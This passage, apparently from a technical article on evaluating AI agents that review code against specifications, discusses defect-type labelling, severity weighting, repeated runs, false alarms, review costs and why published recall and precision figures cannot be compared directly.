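Models often name the wrong type of defect. When models correctly rejected a faulty program in Jin and Chen's 2026 study, their explanations described the right symptom in 91 to 100 percent of cases but named the right type of defect in only 38 to 75 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark. The symptom is easier to get right because it can be as general as "incorrect output". In one case, a function for counting digits stopped when the remaining number reached 12 instead of 0. The model worked out the consequences correctly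 but reported missing logic, while the benchmark classed the defect as a wrong value.

It is better to score the finding and the label separately. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in written research ideas, does this by hiding the true and reported type labels from the model that judges whether a description identifies the known gap. The team can then compare the two labels in a table. The table below is for the refund run, supposing that the agent mislabelled the approval limit, and leaves out the duplicate and the unplanned defect.

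| True type | Reported as missing | Reported as incorrect | Reported as extraneous | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Extraneous | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No misalignment | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |

If a hit required the right label, recall would fall from 6/9 to 5/9. The columns show how reliable each label is. Only one of the three reports labelled extraneous is right. The other two object to code that the service needs: the function that converts dollars to cents and a routine log message. The agent also misses most of the extraneous code that the team planted.

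### Weighting by severity

The nine misalignments aren't equally harmful, so the team might give more weight to the serious ones. Suppose it gives three points each to the missing protection against repeated requests, the approval limit, the wrong card and the bulk endpoint, and one point to each of the others. The agent then earns 12 of 17 points, or 71 percent. If the team also gives three points to the posting of customers' names to a chat channel, the score falls to 12 of 19, or 63 percent.

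Changing one disputed weight moves the result by eight points, so the team should set the weights before it sees any reports and publish the unweighted recall as well. A list of the serious misalignments the agent missed may be more useful than either figure.

### Repeated runs

An agent can give different reports each time it runs. In PROBE, an average of 57 percent of what GPT-5.6 Luna reported in one run appeared in another, and the average for Muse Spark 1.3 was 63 percent. Combining several runs therefore finds more bugs. Five runs of Muse Spark together found 26.7 percent of the known bugs, compared with an average of 15.9 percent for one run.

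Combining runs also accumulates mistakes. Luna had produced 5,689 different reports after five runs and 7,472 after ten. A project contains a finite number of bugs, so if new reports keep appearing indefinitely, a growing share of them must be wrong. Keeping only the reports that appeared in all ten Luna runs raised precision to 10.5 percent, from 7 percent for a single run, but lowered recall.

The share of bugs an agent finds in at least one of five runs isn't comparable to the share another agent finds in a single run. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), an agent that wrote tests from a specification caught 41.1 percent of a set of historical bugs in one run and 63.2 percent in at least one of five runs.

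Repeating runs doesn't make up for a small number of planted misalignments. In the same study, a comparison agent without the specification had the same result on every run for 59 of the 90 bugs, either always catching the bug or always missing it. Ten runs on the refund service's three extraneous implementations would produce 30 results, but these would be much closer to three independent observations than to 30. Song averaged the three runs for each of 30 documents and programs and treated the averages as 30 observations.

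A second run with a different model may find more errors than a second run with the same one. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7 percent. But the second model may have been the better reviewer, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. The original outputs of the same-model reviews are also missing, so nobody can fully check that part of the data.

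Song excluded 14 sessions that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, on the grounds that a failed call is not a review. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model reviews code. A team choosing an agent for daily use should also report recall with failed runs counted as zero, because it would have to deal with those failures.

### False alarms on the clean copy

The clean copy of the service has no planted mistakes, so almost every report on it is wrong, and precision is close to zero whether the agent makes one report or 20. The number of false alarms is the more useful figure to compare. A report that the service records the wrong employee isn't a false alarm, because that mistake was in the original code.

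The clean copy also better reflects ordinary use, where misalignments are rarer. If the agent found the only real misalignment in a service but raised the same four false alarms, its precision would be 20 percent.

Testing a reviewing agent only on defective code can hide how often it rejects sound code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes to a set of research programs. Automatic checks and a reviewing agent together stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but the agent also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes.

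An agent that rejects 58 percent of sound changes would also reject many faulty ones without finding their defects. To check for this, a model read the reason for each rejection of a planted defect, and 44 of the 46 reasons named that defect. Most of the objections to sound changes also pointed to real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests. Whether such an objection is a false alarm depends on what the agent was asked to report. If it was asked for departures from a specification, an incomplete test is a valid finding only if the specification requires that test.

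### What it costs to find and check reports

Running an agent can cost much less than checking its reports. In PROBE, one run of GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort cost $15 and produced 2,774 reports, about half a cent each. The panel of models that judged whether reports were real cost 86 cents per report, so judging all of them would have cost almost $2,400. Human judges would cost more. An evaluation should therefore give the number of reports somebody has to read for each real misalignment, alongside the model fees. In the refund run, somebody has to read 12 reports for seven different defects.

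In PROBE, higher spending raised recall but also raised the cost per bug found. Luna at its highest effort found 17.3 percent of the known bugs for $131, or about 31 cents per bug. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found 20.8 percent for $1,185, or about $2.30 per bug.

Some evaluations limit how much a person has to read by counting only the first few items an agent reports. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests agents that review proposed code changes, and counts a bug as caught only if it appears among the agent's top five comments. An agent can't succeed by submitting a long list, but up to four of the five comments can be wrong without affecting the score. Under this rule, the refund run could score anywhere from zero to five out of nine, depending on the order of its reports.

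### Why the published figures cannot be ranked together

The headline figures in this field answer different questions:

| Study | What the figure measures | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Specification as Quality Gate* | Runs in which a reviewer named the planted fault in one function | 0–100% | False alarms on correct code |
| Jin and Chen | Correct programs that a model rejected (lower is better) | 22.5–91.9% | Whether the model catches faulty programs |
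| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | Known real discrepancies found | 46.7% | False reports |
| Zhong and colleagues | Requirements for which the agent's checks made no mistake (faithfulness rate) | 62.9% | Code that no requirement mentions |
| Zheng and colleagues (RFCAudit) | Reports that were correct | 81.9% | Bugs the agent missed |
| Kamba and colleagues (SPECA) | Contest defects found without hand-written properties | 8 of 15 | False reports |
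| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs people found before merging that were in the top five comments | 79.6% | False comments among the five |
| Paina and colleagues | Bugs fixed by maintainers that the agent found | 20.8% | Real bugs that nobody fixed |
| Broccia and colleagues | Students' average F1 on faulty requirements | 0.464 | Whether precision or recall was low |

Several of these studies report the figure omitted from the headline separately. RFCAudit's 81.9 percent is precision and SciCoQA's 46.7 percent is recall, so comparing them doesn't show which system is better. The refund run alone could appear in such a table as 67 percent for recall, 64 percent for precision, 100 percent for incorrect implementations or 33 percent for extraneous ones.

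Recall can also differ widely between studies because the tasks differ. Claude Opus 5 achieved the 79.6 percent recall in the code-review study, which gave it the change that had introduced the bug. In PROBE, it had to search the whole project, and it found 21.2 percent of the known bugs when auditing five of the projects at a lower effort setting.
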